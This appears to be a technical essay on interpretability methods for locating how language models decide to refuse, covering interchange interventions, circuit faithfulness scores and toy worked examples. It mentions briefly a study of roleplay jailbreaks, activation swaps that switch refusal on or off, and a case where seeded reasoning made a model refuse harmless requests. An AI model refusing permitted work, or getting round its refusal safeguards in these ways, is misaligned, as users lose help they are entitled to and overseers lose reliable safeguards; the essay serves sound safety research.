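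Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions by training a rotation matrix R, which expresses an activation in new coordinates. For each training pair, DAS rotates the base and source activations, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's prediction. The researcher chooses the layer and, in the original version, the number of coordinates k.

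Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The natural high-level model has a variable for each pair that records whether it matches. In the best setting, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent for this model, whereas a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. Another high-level model, which stores the identity of the first object and makes the comparisons at the end, never scored above 55 per cent. Both high-level models solve the task perfectly, so only the interventions could distinguish them.

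In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found directions that scored 100 per cent as a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second search inside those directions split them almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. The network had stored the two words, not the relation between them. Directions that pass every swap for Harmful could similarly hold the request's verb and object, with later layers working out whether the combination is harmful.

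DAS also searches for whatever raises the score, so a flexible enough map can produce a match that has little to do with the network's ordinary computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that researchers generally assume a well-fitting map is enough evidence for the high-level model.

### Reading a score below 100 per cent

If every swap matches, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network for the variables and inputs tested. Large networks almost never reach this, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues interpret a lower IIA as approximate abstraction on average. An IIA of α means that, for a base and source drawn at random, the network does what the high-level model predicts with probability α. The prediction can still fail much more often for a particular kind of request.

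The most useful precedent for refusal is *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model (not the instruction set of the same name that Arditi and colleagues used). Wu and colleagues told the model to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise. They tested four high-level models of how it might do this, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

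| Variable or variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two bounds as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gap between 0.90 and 0.72 understates how much better the stronger hypotheses fit, because the weaker ones started from a higher baseline. Alpaca answered only 85 per cent of the prompts correctly, which also limits the score. All four high-level models always give the right answer, so they can predict the network's mistakes only by luck. The first two therefore fit about as well as one could expect.

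Wu and colleagues also learned the directions on one price range and tested them on another, where the directions scored 0.95. This transfer is good evidence that the directions carry a general comparison and not facts about particular prices. Wu and colleagues note that a score of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. They add that a failed search would not prove that the structure is absent, because the network might encode the variable non-linearly.

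### Setting up the test for refusal

The chain from Harmful to Refuse to Opening is already a high-level model. The alignment map could follow Zhao and colleagues' finding, described in *Minionese*, by assigning Harmful to the tokens of the instruction and Refuse to the tokens after it. Refuse is easier to swap because every prompt ends with the same few tokens. Instructions differ in length, so to swap Harmful the researcher has to decide which source token corresponds to which base token, or write pairs of instructions that line up word for word.

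To tell Harmful and Refuse apart, the test needs harmful requests that the model answers. The model still appears to represent these requests as harmful. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sorts activations into regions and calls a region harmful if all its members come from harmful prompts. Of the harmful prompts that the models answered, 75 of 78 for Llama and 32 of 34 for Gemma fell in harmful regions. This evidence is correlational, but it fits a causal model with two variables better than a causal model with one.

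The high-level model must then include a reason for the difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a candidate. When a model has access to software tools, it retains substantial information about harmfulness but applies a different threshold for refusing. Suppose, more starkly than in that study, that a model refuses every harmful request in plain chat and none when a tool is present. The rule for Refuse becomes "Harmful is yes and there is no tool", and the predictions for the two variables separate:

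| Base | Source | After swapping Harmful | After swapping Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, chat | Harmful, chat | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful, chat | Harmless, chat | answers | answers |
| Harmless, chat | Harmful, tool | refuses | answers |
| Harmful, chat | Harmful, tool | refuses | answers |
| Harmful, tool | Harmful, chat | answers | refuses |

Only pairs like those in the last three rows can show which of the two variables a component carries. A study that used only ordinary harmful and harmless requests in plain chat would have only pairs like those in the first two rows, and collecting more of them would not settle the question.

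Someone also has to assign a value of Harmful to every request for the high-level model. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data and model outputs, separates a function that detects whether a response is a refusal from one that predicts, from the prompt alone, whether a refusal should occur. People disagree about when a refusal should occur. If annotators call a request harmful and the network treats it as harmless, the swap may count as an error even though the network computes Harmful and then Refuse. A researcher could leave out contested requests, but the result would then apply only to clear cases.

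Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions for eleven categories, including incomplete and unsupported requests as well as hate speech and help with crime. A model that declines a harmless request because it lacks some information would contradict the chain. So either the claim has to exclude such requests, or the high-level model needs another cause of Refuse.

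### Pairs that differ only in harmfulness

Many studies extract a refusal direction from two unrelated sets of prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca. An interchange test on these sets could misidentify a component that tracks topic or phrasing as Harmful.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reduces the problem by pairing 588 harmful requests with harmless ones from the same field. For example, it pairs a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. The two prompts share a topic, but a request to write something still differs in form from a question about how people do something.

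There may be no pair of requests that differ only in harmfulness, since changing whether a request is harmful means changing some of its words. Different kinds of imperfect pair can still rule out different explanations. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation patching, generates two kinds of harmless neighbour for each harmful request. One keeps the request's structure and replaces its intent, while the other reuses its alarming words in a harmless context. The second kind is a good source for testing whether a component responds only to vocabulary. If patching in the component's value from a harmless request containing the word "bomb" makes the model refuse to discuss yoga, the component does not carry Harmful as the chain defines it.

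Swaps between different pairs are also useful. The variable Harmful is "yes" for both a request about fraud and a request about malware, so its value from either request should have the same effect. A component that scored well within matched pairs but badly between them would carry something more specific than harm.

### Turning a reply into an output

Wu and colleagues could read their output from a single token, "Yes" or "No". A refusal is free text, so κ has to be a labelling rule, and reasonable rules conflict. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if the assistant then does it. A judge of harmful compliance would usually give that response the opposite label, so switching rules would change the IIA without any change to the network.

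Labelling errors lower a high score. Suppose that κ is wrong about a share e of responses, whichever label is correct, and that the true IIA is a. The measured value is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

*Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven classifiers, and the best agreed with human labels on 95.1 per cent of 2,250 responses. At that error rate, a perfect high-level model would score about 95 per cent, and one with a true IIA of 90 per cent would score about 86 per cent.

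Some responses are neither refusals nor answers. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) counts refusal and harmful compliance separately for 128 pairs of prompts. When it replaced the activations of certain attention heads in a Llama model, refusals rose by 60.2 percentage points and harmful compliance fell by only 55.5. The difference is about six responses that had been neither. If κ had just two values, "refusal" and "anything else", a swap that made the network produce nonsense would count as correct whenever the high-level model predicted an answer. Adding a third value, "other", which the high-level model never predicts, ensures that nonsense always counts as an error.

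The decision to refuse may also extend over many tokens. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* reads only the first token, so it misses any later change in the decision. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of refusals triggered by emotional language, steers at one position when it scores the first token and throughout the reply when it scores the whole response. Steering can continue through the reply because the researcher adds the same direction at each token. There is no obvious way to continue an interchange, because once the base and source replies contain different words, their twentieth tokens, for example, no longer correspond. The cleanest design swaps only at the prompt and labels the complete reply, which tests whether the decision is in place by the time the model begins to write.

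For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the request alone may not determine whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, started the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B with text arguing that a harmless request was harmful, and the model refused in all seven cases. The same prompt can also produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) extracts its direction from prompts whose outcome is consistent. An interchange test could select its requests in the same way, or its high-level model could predict the probability of refusal.

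### Has anyone run the test?

A literature search, mainly of preprints, found no study that reports IIA for refusal or harmfulness. Part of the reason may be that early attempts at detailed analysis were discouraging. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an online account of research by Arditi and colleagues, reports that they first looked for a refusal circuit using activation patching and related methods. They found its rough outlines but "struggled to use this to gain significant insight into refusal", so they turned to studying directions instead.

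Some later experiments come close to measuring IIA. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) presents a proposition as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by an affirmation. In 13 selected cases, the model refused the statement but not the other two versions. Restoring the difference in activations between the statement and the affirmed question brought refusal back in 12 of them. One could call this an IIA of 92 per cent for a variable Refuse, but every swap should have produced a refusal, so a change that made the model refuse any prompt would have scored just as well. The difference also covered the hidden states at 21 token positions, so it could have included many features other than a decision to refuse.

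Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment comes closest to a full test. He swapped activations in OLMo-3-7B between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how far the model's state moved along the refusal direction. When he limited the swap to 16 directions associated with moral content, it reproduced 24 per cent of the full swap's effect on refusal (95 per cent interval 13 to 41) and 66 per cent of its effect on the model's moral judgements. He concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of its wider moral knowledge. Some doubt remains, because the interval for the difference between the limited and full swaps includes zero.

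The 24 per cent is a share of an effect, averaged over pairs, not a share of correct predictions. Every swap could move the state a quarter of the way along the refusal direction without ever changing the reply. OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of even the most severe requests in the study, so the number of changed replies would have been low in any case. A model that refuses reliably would be a better choice for an IIA test.

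The same study shows why such a test should report results for each swap direction separately. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, swapping in harmful content moved the model towards refusal, but swapping it out had no consistent effect. Swapping it out did have a consistent effect at earlier layers, which suggests that refusal was already determined by layer 16. If every swap towards refusal succeeded at that layer and every swap away from it failed, the IIA on pairs that differ in harmfulness would be 50 per cent. A disturbance that made the model refuse regardless of the source would give the same score.

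## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality ask of a circuit?

Interchange intervention accuracy needs a causal model with named variables, whereas circuit researchers start with a list of parts and test whether the network can produce the behaviour with those parts alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for judging such a list in *Interpretability in the Wild*. (This is not the Wang who measured refusal in 14 languages.) They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a much simpler task than refusal. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John".

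### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues measure the logit difference between the correct name and the other one. It averages 3.56 over their sentences, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. Most of the 26 heads in their circuit work in three steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes two negative heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to and so make the model less confident.

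The test of the circuit ablates every head outside it and leaves the MLPs unchanged. Each ablated head's output is replaced with its mean over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This preserves what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

Let L(C) be the mean logit difference when only the heads in circuit C are intact, and L(M) the value for the whole model. C∖K is the circuit with a subset K of its heads ablated as well, and M∖K is the whole model with only K ablated. The criteria are then:

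- Faithfulness: |L(M) − L(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |L(C∖K) − L(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components for which |L(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − L(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. This gap is 13 per cent of the model's value, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

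### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, they expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

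A circuit without the backups could still be faithful, because the backups do little while the name movers work. The completeness test is meant to catch this omission. If K is the set of name movers, removing K from the incomplete circuit leaves nothing to copy the name, while removing K from the model leaves the backups to do it, so the two logit differences differ greatly. Both ablations are needed because neither result alone would show that the circuit is missing something.

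A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and the circuit stayed close to the model each time. They then searched for bad cases by building K one head at a time. At each step they took a random sample of heads and added the one that made the largest difference to the circuit. For some of the resulting subsets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what the circuit lacks.

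They also scored a simpler circuit that omits the backups and the negative heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so someone who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it. But tests that remove random subsets or whole groups of heads readily show that it is incomplete.

### What counts as a necessary part

Minimality has to allow for backups too. Removing one backup head from an otherwise intact circuit changes almost nothing, so testing heads one at a time would discard it. The criterion therefore lets the researcher ablate other heads first. For example, with three of the four heads that steer attention away from "John" already ablated, removing one particular remaining head lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a change of 19 per cent of the model's 3.56. For the least important backups, removing the head after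 ablating the best subset of other heads that Wang and colleagues found lowers the difference from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1 per cent of the model's.

Removing a part can raise or lower the logit difference, and either change counts in favour of keeping the part. For example, with one negative head ablated, removing the other raises the logit difference from 3.27 to 4.07. A circuit therefore meets the minimality criterion if every part makes a difference under some condition, even if a smaller circuit could perform the task. If a change of 1 per cent is enough, the requirement is weak.

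### The normalised scores F and N

A gap of 0.46 means little to someone who studies a different task with a different output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore place the circuit's result on a scale from the corrupted run, at 0, to the clean run, at 1. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu pair this faithfulness score with the ablation loss. If m is the output measure, the two scores are

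F = (m(only C clean) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

N = (m(clean) − m(only C corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted)).

Suppose the refusal log-odds are 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, a gap of 10. If they are 4 when only the circuit keeps its clean values, F is 9/10. If they are 2 when only the circuit is corrupted, N is 3/10. The circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, but the rest of the model retains most of it without the circuit, which suggests a second route to refusal. If the scores were reversed, the circuit would contain something the model needs for the behaviour but lack other necessary parts.

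Both scores are special cases of the completeness test. When K is empty, the test compares the whole circuit with the whole model, and they differ by |1 − F| times the gap. When K is the entire circuit, the test compares a fully corrupted model with one in which only the circuit is corrupted. In the example these are at −5 and 2, and the difference of 7 is (1 − N) times the gap. A paper that reports F and N for a circuit of 26 heads has checked two of the 67 million subsets. The worst cases in GPT-2 small were subsets that contained some of the circuit but not all of it.

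F can exceed 100 per cent when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the behaviour. Suppose that a head outside the circuit normally lowers the refusal log-odds by 2. Corrupting it removes that effect, so an otherwise perfect circuit reaches 7 instead of 5, and F is 120 per cent. F falls below zero when the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model. In the same example, a result of −6 gives −10 per cent. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a negative score, −0.85, for a circuit with 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections. The circuit was tested on a three-person version of the indirect-object task, the same version used to find it.

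A faithfulness score of 120 per cent is as far from the model's behaviour as one of 80 per cent, even though it looks better. A circuit may also score 100 per cent because its errors cancel, for example when it omits one part that promotes refusal and another that opposes it equally strongly. Hanna and colleagues raise this possibility about one of their best results, a circuit for naming the category a word belongs to. It was fully faithful, but it may have reached that score by missing important heads that lower performance.

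### Where the 85 per cent threshold comes from

Many papers call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85 per cent. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, who apply this rule to refusal, credit it to Hanna and colleagues. In a comparison of automatic methods for finding circuits, Hanna and colleagues say only that they aim for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the model's connections that recover at least 85 per cent of its performance. They then take the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent on each task and compare these circuits across tasks. They give no reason there for choosing 85 over 80 or 90. The indirect-object circuit, at 87 per cent, would just pass, but they don't offer that as a justification.

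Such a threshold can determine the result of a comparison. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same text, one normally and one to withstand small disturbances of its inputs. He then counted the connections a circuit for the indirect-object task needed in each.

| Required F | Connections, normal model | Connections, robust model |
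|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70 per cent the normal model appears to have the simpler circuit, at 85 per cent the two models tie, and at 95 per cent the robust model needs an eighth as many connections. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the tie may hide a small difference. He considers anything below 85 per cent too incomplete to call a circuit, which makes the 70 per cent result irrelevant to circuit size. But that cutoff is also a convention, and the result still changes above it. At 95 per cent the normal model's "circuit" contains half of its 32,491 connections. Elimadi reports the whole curve of F against size, which is more informative than reporting only whether a circuit passes a threshold.

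### One circuit with many scores

F also depends on how the researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices this involves and find that seven earlier studies each used a different combination. They then rescore the indirect-object circuit, varying three of the choices.

One choice is whether to ablate components or the connections between them. Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives, while replacing it on a single connection changes what only one of them receives. The 87 per cent score came from ablating components. Ablating connections gives substantially higher scores, and the median is well over 100 per cent when Miller and colleagues also respect the token positions that the circuit specifies. They find this concerning because this version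 of the test best fits the claim made by Wang and colleagues, who describe their circuit in terms of connections and positions.

Scores also depend on the replacement value, which can be a mean over many sentences or the value from one other sentence. Miller and colleagues call the second option resampling. It gave lower scores than the mean, but the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated components. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position, including those where a component is active according to the circuit.

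The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, or 100 per cent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when they took the percentages first. They also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

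These choices partly determine what task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information in place, so the connection seems unnecessary, while setting its value to zero removes the information and breaks the network. Both tests give a correct circuit, but zeroing gives one for a task that includes working out positions, and resampling gives one for a task that takes them as given.

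### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the three criteria to a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt labels a dozen sentences with one of two arbitrary words, for example one for pleasant experiences and one for unpleasant ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence that the model has to label by inferring the rule. "Reader" heads find the examples that match the last sentence and copy their labels, while "brake" heads work against the label that appeared most recently. The output measure is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other.

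They kept a chosen set of heads at the end of the prompt and replaced the outputs of the other heads there with those from another prompt that used the same two labels. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model retrieves a label, not how it stores the examples. The scores below follow from their margins if we treat the run that keeps no heads as the corrupted run.

| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels | F | Margin, rare-word labels | F |
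|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 100% | 1.14 | 100% |
| None | −0.14 | 0% | 0.19 | 0% |
| About 79, chosen at random | −0.10 | 6% | 0.16 | −3% |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 59% | 0.67 | 51% |
| 189 in the enlarged circuit | 1.44 | 229% | 2.40 | 233% |

In Gao and Gao's summary, the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin. The random set shows that not just any 79 heads could do this. Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, and the resulting circuit outperformed the intact model. They attribute this to the late heads still missing from the circuit, which they say reduce performance on balance.

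They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the other heads there no longer reduces performance. This is a looser sense of "complete" than the original one. The 79-head circuit differs from the intact model's margin by 0.28 and 0.47, and the 189-head circuit by 0.89 and 1.26, so the larger circuit is better at the task but worse at reproducing the model. If the missing heads reduce the intact model's performance, they are part of how it produces its answer, and a complete circuit would include them.

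The replacement value mattered even more here than in GPT-2. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, their circuit retained nothing, but neither did random sets of heads, so the test could no longer distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. In an early version, they mistakenly mixed prompts with different label pairs, which shifted results by up to 1, more than the margin for symbol labels.

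Replacing activations with their averages over ordinary text can work in other networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero. When they replaced every activation outside a circuit with its average over the training data, the circuit still performed its task. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One of them, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

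Gao and Gao found no circuit as compact in Qwen3-4B. Ablating 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao attribute these small individual effects to the heads' limited output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. They conclude that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model, and they describe groups of heads instead of a minimal set. They acknowledge that they did not run the conditional test, which ablates other heads first. Many of the readers might pass it, as the backup name movers did.

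### Where an effect flows and what the parts represent

None of these scores measures what information a component's value carries. The indirect-object circuit would score the same 87 per cent whether the heads that steer attention away from "John" passed on the name or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with interchange interventions. They replaced the heads' values with values from source sentences in which the repeated name, its position or both were reversed, and measured the logit difference for the original answer.

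| | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A high-level model in which the heads carry only the name predicts that the answer changes only in the bottom row. By these averages, that prediction is wrong in two of the four cells. A model in which the heads carry only the position is right in all four, so it would score clearly higher on interchange accuracy. Reversing the name still lowers the logit difference by about 2 in either column, but this is never enough to change the preferred answer. Interchange accuracy based on that answer would therefore miss the name's smaller effect.

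Gao and Gao use the same kind of evidence to test what the model stores with each label. In one set of prompts, replacing an example's sentence with one from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, while replacing it with a different sentence from the same class changed the margin by 0.08. The model therefore retrieves labels by the sentence's class rather than its details. Counting the heads needed to recover the margin could not have revealed this.

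For refusal, interchange accuracy could likewise test whether the parts of a faithful circuit represent Harmful, Refuse or only a correlated topic. But even if a coordinate passes every swap for Refuse, we may still not know which heads compute it, or whether other heads would take over if those heads were ablated.

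## Why can removal and interchange tests disagree about the same component?

Removal sets a component to one fixed value, while interchange sets it to the values it takes on other inputs. The two tests can disagree even in a model small enough to work out by hand. In the following invented example, each request produces two numbers, z and w, and the model refuses when z + w is at least 2.

| Request | z | w | z + w | Response |
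|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Harmful, type A | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmful, type B | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuses |

Type A might be requests that openly ask for something dangerous, and type B might be requests that contain two weaker signs of harm.

Suppose a researcher claims that z alone carries the decision to refuse. Setting z to 0 lowers the sum to 0 for type A and 1 for type B, so the model no longer refuses any harmful requests. Adding 2 to z on a harmless request raises the sum to 2, so the model refuses every harmless request. The claim scores 100 per cent on both of the usual tests, and z is necessary and sufficient for refusal in the sense that Arditi and colleagues use.

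For an interchange test, the claim becomes a high-level model with one variable, Refuse, which the alignment map assigns to z. If z carries the whole decision, replacing its value on a base request with its value on a source request should produce the source's response. Three requests give nine ordered pairs of base and source, including each request paired with itself.

| Base | Source of z | z + w after the swap | Predicted response | Actual response |
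|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | answers | answers |
| Harmless | Type A | 2 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless | Type B | 1 | refuses | answers |
| Type A | Harmless | 0 | answers | answers |
| Type A | Type A | 2 | refuses | refuses |
| Type A | Type B | 1 | refuses | answers |
| Type B | Harmless | 1 | answers | answers |
| Type B | Type A | 3 | refuses | refuses |
| Type B | Type B | 2 | refuses | refuses |

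Seven of the nine responses match the prediction, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 78 per cent. Both failures have a type B source. A type B request has a z of only 1, and the model refuses it because w supplies the rest. When its z is copied into a request where w is 0, the model does not refuse.

The removal and addition tests did not reveal this second path because they cover only three of the nine rows. Removing z sets it to zero, its value on a harmless request, so removing it from types A and B repeats the two swaps with a harmless source. Adding 2 to z on a harmless request repeats the swap with a type A source. All three results match the claim, and none of the usual tests puts the z of a type B request into another type of request.

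The accuracy also depends on which requests the researcher includes. Without type B, only four swaps remain and all of them match, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. If half of the test requests were harmless and one in ten of the harmful ones were type B, the accuracy would be 95 per cent. The claim would still be wrong about why the model refuses every type B request.

### What would a component with no effect score?

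If z had no effect, every swap would leave the base's response unchanged. The prediction would still be correct whenever the base and source normally get the same response, which happens in five of the nine pairs, so z would score 56 per cent. More generally, if the model refuses a share p of the test requests, a component with no effect scores p² + (1 − p)² on a claim of this kind. This baseline is 50 per cent when p is a half and 82 per cent when p is nine tenths, so an accuracy of 80 per cent could be well above the baseline or slightly below it.

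One remedy is to rescale the score so that no effect gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1:

rescaled score = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (7/9 − 5/9) / (4/9) = 50 per cent.

Another option is to use only pairs for which the high-level model predicts a changed response. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls these pairs "impactful". *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only these pairs and reports how often the output changes to the predicted one. The toy model has four such pairs: the harmless base with each harmful source, and each harmful base with the harmless source. Component z succeeds on three of them, and a component with no effect succeeds on none.

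These two remedies give different scores, 50 and 75 per cent, because they treat the pair with a type A base and a type B source differently. The response there should remain a refusal, but the swap turns it into an answer. The rescaled score subtracts this unwanted change from the three successes, which leaves two out of four. The score on impactful pairs excludes that pair.

A component can affect the model's response and still get a rescaled score of zero. We can test the same claim about w. Swapping w changes the response twice, both times on a type B base. Only one of those changes matches the prediction, so w also scores five out of nine, even though the model would answer every type B request without it.

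Geiger and colleagues also propose reporting partial success by finding the largest set of inputs within which every swap works in both directions. They did this with 1,000 examples, or a million ordered pairs, in a network that judges how two sentences are logically related. In the toy model, this set contains the harmless and type A requests. The researcher could then say that z carries the decision for these requests and that type B requests need another explanation, which a score of 78 per cent does not show.

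### A circuit score for the same component

Suppose the researcher instead treats z as a circuit, keeps its values and sets w to zero. The faithfulness score F is based on the mean of z + w over types A and B, which is 2 in the clean run and 0 when both numbers come from a harmless request. With w at zero, z + w stays at 2 for type A but falls to 1 for type B, so the mean is 1.5 and F is 75 per cent. But the model now refuses only type A, which is half of the harmful requests.

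| Measure | z | w |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests after setting it to 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Refusal rate on harmless requests after adding 2 to it | 100% | 100% |
| IIA over all nine swaps | 78% | 56% |
| IIA rescaled against no effect | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the four impactful pairs | 75% | 25% |
| F when only it keeps its value | 75% | 25% |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests when only it keeps its value | 50% | 0% |

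All of these scores correctly describe a network whose entire rule we know. A high-level model with two variables whose sum the network compares with 2 would score 100 per cent on every swap.

### One attention head in three models

The same kind of disagreement appears in real models. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that turn a model's detection of sensitive content into a refusal. The study tested Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B on 120 matched pairs of prompts each. For Qwen, the sensitive prompts concern Chinese politics. One pair consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the same question about the Berlin Wall.

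Direct output attribution estimates how strongly a head's own output pushes the final logits towards refusal tokens and away from an answer token. He first ranked Qwen's 1,152 heads by this measure, and L17.H17 (head 17 in layer 17) came 292nd. A researcher who kept only the top-ranked heads would have discarded it.

Frank then tested ten heads by interchange. He had the model write a short answer to each control prompt and measured how improbable that answer was after the control prompt and after the sensitive one. The increase in improbability is the gap. His measure of necessity is the share of this gap that closes when one head in the sensitive run takes its value from the control run. His measure of sufficiency is the share that opens when the head in the control run takes its value from the sensitive run. In symbols, if ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token of the control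 answer, s is the sensitive prompt, c the control prompt and h the head,

necessity = (ℓ(s) − ℓ(s; h ← c)) / (ℓ(s) − ℓ(c))

sufficiency = (ℓ(c; h ← s) − ℓ(c)) / (ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)),

where each numerator and denominator is averaged over the pairs before the division.

Among the ten heads, L17.H17 had the strongest combination of necessity (1.13 per cent) and sufficiency (0.34 per cent). Frank simulated 10,000 results by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's effects, and none was as large, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

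These percentages are effect sizes, not interchange accuracies. The swap closes about a ninetieth of the gap on average. Frank's test has no high-level model whose predictions could be right or wrong. A head with such a small effect would probably change few responses, so its interchange accuracy would be close to the baseline for no effect.

The gap in Qwen, and so the result for L17.H17, also has more to do with how a sensitive topic shifts the model's answer than with refusal. According to automated labels, which missed some refusals, the unmodified model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. It answered most of the others factually or with a political slant.

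Finally, Frank set each model's leading head to zero and measured whether selected later heads still pushed as strongly towards refusal.

| Model | Leading head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

He concludes that the head in each model is an early trigger for a process that many later heads carry out. A small control experiment in Qwen supports this. Across 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths. The most disruptive random head weakened them by 7.7 per cent, so the difference is clear but not enormous.

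### From internal effects to refusals

Frank tested whether such heads affect what a model writes by generating responses from Phi-4-mini to 120 safety prompts, with and without interventions on its heads. Human raters labelled 33 responses per condition without knowing which condition each came from.

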